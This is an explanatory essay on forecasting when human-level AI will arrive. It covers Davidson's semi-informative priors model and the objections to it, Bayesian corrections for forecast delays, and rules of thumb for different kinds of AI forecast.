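Even if old predictions are a poor guide to how far off today's are, the long wait for human-level AI is evidence that building it is hard. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) estimated how strong that evidence is. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and heard each year only that AGI had not arrived and how much effort had gone into it. He defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any person, at no greater cost.

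Davidson treats each year as an attempt with a fixed but unknown chance of success. Before the first attempt, the forecaster estimates that chance as *p*. In the version he mostly uses, this is like having already seen one success in 1/*p* attempts. Each failed year adds one attempt and no success, so after *n* failed years the chance of success in the next year is:

1 ÷ (1/*p* + *n*)

Davidson's preferred value for *p* is 1/300. By 2026 there had been 70 failed years, which lowers the yearly chance only to 1/370.

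The chance of at least one success in the next *k* years is:

*k* ÷ (1/*p* + *n* + *k* − 1)

With *p* at 1/300, the chance of AGI in the first ten years of research is 3.2%. After 70 years of failure, the chance for the next ten years is 2.6%. A forecaster who shared Simon's optimism and gave AGI an even chance of arriving within 20 years would have a *p* of 1/21, and so a 33% chance for the first ten years. After 70 years of failure, the chance for the next ten would be 10%. The long wait is therefore strong evidence against the founders' view, but it barely affects the view of someone who always expected AGI to take centuries.

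This also means that past failure alone can't justify a very low forecast. Davidson found that a probability much below 5% for AGI by 2036 has to come mainly from a belief, held before any research began, that the problem would take hundreds or thousands of years.

He based his choice of *p* on four reference classes, and he considered all four arguments fairly weak.

| Reference class | Implied chance in the first year |
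| --- | --- |
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | more than 1/3,000, perhaps 1/300 or even 1/50 |
| High-impact technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020 | less than 1/100 |
| Technologies that transform work and society | less than 1/130 |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | about 1/170 |

With *p* at 1/300 and each year as one attempt, the chance of AGI by 2036 was 4%. Davidson also tried counting each 1% increase in total research to date as one attempt. He estimated that AI research was growing by about 11% a year, compared with 4.3% for American research as a whole. That gives AI about two and a half times as many attempts a year as a typical field, which raised the chance to 8%. Counting attempts by growth in computing power raised it to 15%. His combined estimate was 8%, with a range from 1% to 18%, and he put the chance by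 2100 at 20%. If AGI had not arrived by the end of 2025, his estimate for 2036 would fall to 4.6%.

### Objections to Davidson's model

Readers of *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a LessWrong post explaining the model, argued about the model's assumption that every attempt has the same chance of success. One objected that the earliest attempts at any invention have almost no chance, while later ones become nearly certain to succeed once the groundwork is in place. Another replied that Thomas Edison tried thousands of plant materials for his light-bulb filament and could have found a good one early or late. The first reader answered that Edison's search was only the last part of a much longer effort, and that thousands of inventors in ancient Greece could have worked for centuries without making a light bulb.

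The first reader is right about the history of inventions. Davidson defends the assumption by arguing that it makes little difference to the result. He also built models in which researchers have to complete several steps in order. In these models the chance of success starts close to zero, but after about 50 years it is within a factor of two of the simple model's, because the forecaster doesn't know how many steps remain. This defence works only for someone who has no idea how far the work has got. Forecasters who can see which steps AI has completed should use that information.

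A commenter on a summary of the work, *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, pointed out that the same reasoning should apply to other ambitious technologies, such as mind reading or a cure for ageing. Davidson had used this as a check. If scientists were pursuing ten transformative technologies and each had a 1/50 chance every year, two would arrive in an average decade, far more than history suggests. This is one reason he kept *p* below 1/100.

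The model's most important limitation, which Davidson states himself, is that it ignores everything AI can do. He says it becomes less useful when people can measure how far a project has come and how fast it is moving, as they can with transistors on a chip. His estimate is a starting point to combine with evidence about progress.

Davidson's model gives AGI about an 11% chance by 2050, or odds of roughly 1 to 8. LEAP's experts gave it about 40% in spring 2026, or odds of 2 to 3. To move from the first figure to the second, a forecaster must think the progress seen so far was about five times as likely if AGI arrives by 2050 as if it doesn't. This factor is approximate because the definitions differ slightly. A sceptic who accepts Davidson's starting point but rejects the experts' figure is disputing whether recent progress is evidence that strong.

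### Combining past delays with recent results

The same kind of reasoning can produce a correction for forecast dates. The correction is easiest to work out using the logarithm of the delay ratio, which treats early and late errors evenly.

Suppose a forecaster starts from the record of late projects and expects the ratio of actual to predicted time to be 1.5, with a spread (standard deviation) of 0.5 in the natural logarithm. This gives about a two-thirds chance that the ratio is between 0.9 and 2.5. Suppose also that recent scored forecasts of AI have an average ratio of 0.6, and that the forecaster gives this average a log spread of 0.3. These numbers are illustrative. In real AI forecasts since 2021, the ratio has ranged from about 0.1 for mathematical milestones to as much as 3 for company leaders' promises.

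Bayes' rule weights each source by 1 divided by its spread squared. The old record gets a weight of 1 ÷ 0.5² = 4, and the recent forecasts get 1 ÷ 0.3² = 11.1. The combined logarithm is:

(4 × ln 1.5 + 11.1 × ln 0.6) ÷ (4 + 11.1) ≈ −0.27

This is a ratio of about 0.76, so a milestone forecast for five years from now should take about 3.8 years.

The answer depends heavily on the figure of 0.3, which assumes that the recent errors were mostly independent. Suppose the average comes from nine forecasts, each with a log spread of 0.9. If the errors are independent, the spread of the average is 0.9 ÷ √9 = 0.3. If every pair of errors has a correlation of *r*, it is:

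0.9 × √((1 + 8*r*) ÷ 9)

With a correlation of 0.375, the spread doubles to 0.6, and the nine forecasts contain only as much information as two or three independent ones. The weight on recent forecasts falls from 11.1 to 2.8, and the combined ratio rises to about 1.03. The five-year forecast then becomes 5.2 years, almost unchanged.

Collecting more forecasts of the same kind would hardly help. With that correlation, even an unlimited number would leave a spread of 0.55 and a ratio of 0.99. Showing that forecasts are generally too late requires forecasts whose errors have different causes.

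The correlation seems substantial, since better language models explain most of the benchmark surprises. The correlation also weakens Sarma and colleagues' view that the move towards earlier dates is a stronger signal because it appears in surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power. The people who use these different methods have all watched the same AI systems improve.

The choice of reference class still matters, though less than it did before the recent evidence. The table repeats the calculation with two other starting ratios, again with a log spread of 0.5. The figures in years are for a five-year forecast.

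| Starting ratio | Recent errors mostly independent | Recent errors correlated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3.5 (the founders of AI) | 0.96, or 4.8 years | 1.70, or 8.5 years |
| 1.5 (late projects) | 0.76, or 3.8 years | 1.03, or 5.2 years |
| 0.9 (fast-improving technologies) | 0.67, or 3.3 years | 0.76, or 3.8 years |

If the recent errors are independent, even someone who starts from the founders' record should slightly shorten the forecast, but if the errors are correlated, that person should add more than three years. Two reasonable people can therefore use the same scores to correct in opposite directions. To settle their disagreement, they would have to discuss how similar today's forecasters are to Simon and how many separate surprises there have been.

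The weights also depend on the forecast's horizon. Nearly all the scored forecasts covered a few years, so they are weaker evidence about a milestone twenty years away. If the forecaster therefore raises the log spread for the scored forecasts to 1, those forecasts get only a fifth of the weight. The ratio becomes 1.25, so a forecast of twenty years becomes twenty-five.

### Rules for different forecasts

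No single ratio suits every AI forecast, but the evidence supports a starting point for each of four common types.

| Type of forecast | Starting point |
| --- | --- |
| A measured ability, up to about three years ahead | Continue the recent trend and add no delay |
| A company's date for its own product, using methods that already work | Multiply the time by 1.2 to 2 |
| Widespread use in dangerous or regulated work | Add a lag to the date of the first convincing demonstration |
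| AGI or HLMI, decades ahead | Keep the central date and widen the range |

FrontierMath is a hard test of the first rule. The best score was 24% after OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, and 40.7% a year later, so the odds of success grew about 2.2-fold. Continuing that growth gives about 54% by mid-September 2026, but the best score had reached 94% by then. A forecaster who assumed that progress would take 1.5 times as long as the trend implied would have done worse, predicting 50%. Someone who measured the trend from the 2% score just before o3 would have predicted 89%. At the end of 2025 nobody could be sure which starting point was better, so a careful forecaster would have given a range that included both predictions.

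Waymo's aim of a million rides a week by the end of 2026 tests the second rule. Waymo announced it about 12 months ahead, so the rule gives a date between March and December 2027. At the pace of its previous doubling, Waymo would reach a million around the middle of 2027, which is within that range. The rule fails when a plan depends on unsolved research. For example, doubling Musk's three-year forecast from 2015 would have predicted a fully autonomous car by 2021.

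Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists illustrates the third rule. Doubling his five-year forecast gives 2026, but hospitals were still offering record numbers of training places in 2025. A larger multiplier would only have produced another arbitrary date. Software could read some scans, but no one had shown that it could do a radiologist's whole job. A forecaster who required that demonstration first would have had no date to add a lag to, and no reason to tell hospitals to stop training people.

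Michie's 1973 poll illustrates the fourth rule. Its median forecast was too early, but 42% of respondents chose more than 50 years, so a reader who used the full range of answers would have given a high probability to what has happened since. In the 2023 survey, the combined forecast gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, and someone planning for AI needs both dates. Sarma and colleagues recommend preparing for several scenarios and deciding in advance what evidence would prompt a review, such as AI completing several-week software projects on its own. METR's November 2026 result of tasks of about one working week is already close to that.

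A forecaster's track record also matters. Company leaders tend to predict their own products too early, while superforecasters and the public have recently predicted AI's abilities too late. These biases can change. Steinhardt greatly underestimated progress on MATH in 2021, then adjusted his approach, and the next result fell slightly below his median. Correcting his new forecast for his earlier caution would have made it less accurate. Corrections should therefore be based on the errors a forecaster has made since last changing their approach, if there are enough to measure.

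### How each side can answer

Someone who expects delay can argue that human-level AI still needs several separate breakthroughs, and that rising benchmark scores don't measure progress on them. Davidson finds that even on very optimistic assumptions, with a 50% chance of solving a problem in the first year, a problem that had resisted 64 years of work would have only a 20% chance of being solved by 2036. The chance of solving two such problems, if they are independent, is 4% (0.2²), and for three it is 0.8% (0.2³). Being able to name three such problems is therefore a much better reason to expect delay than Simon's mistakes alone.

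The calculation's weak point is its assumption that the problems are independent. Davidson notes that if researchers had already solved 997 out of 1,000 problems, the calculation would ignore all of those successes when estimating the last three. Larger language models improved at mathematics, programming and reading at the same time, so progress on one problem has often come with progress on others. Anyone defending the calculation needs to explain why the remaining problems are different.

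People who trust the trend can apply the argument about correlated errors to the old failures too. If the recent surprises count as only a few because they share a cause, the old failures should also count as only a few, because the founders knew one another, used similar methods and wrote within a few years of each other. There is far more data on late projects, but it is uncertain whether it applies to AI forecasts at all. Both points are reasons to widen the spread around the starting ratio of 1.5. If the spread rises from 0.5 to 0.8 and the recent errors are still treated as correlated, the combined ratio falls from 1.03 to 0.83, and the five-year forecast becomes 4.2 years.

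More benchmark results in mathematics and programming will do little to settle this, because they come from the same models and training methods. Forecasts about robots would be a better test. Levermore judged that robotics had progressed more slowly than AI researchers expected up to early 2023. If robots start to beat forecasts as well, it will be harder to attribute the surprises to a single cause. If robots keep falling behind forecasts while benchmark scores rise, forecasters will have good evidence for using different corrections for physical and mental work.
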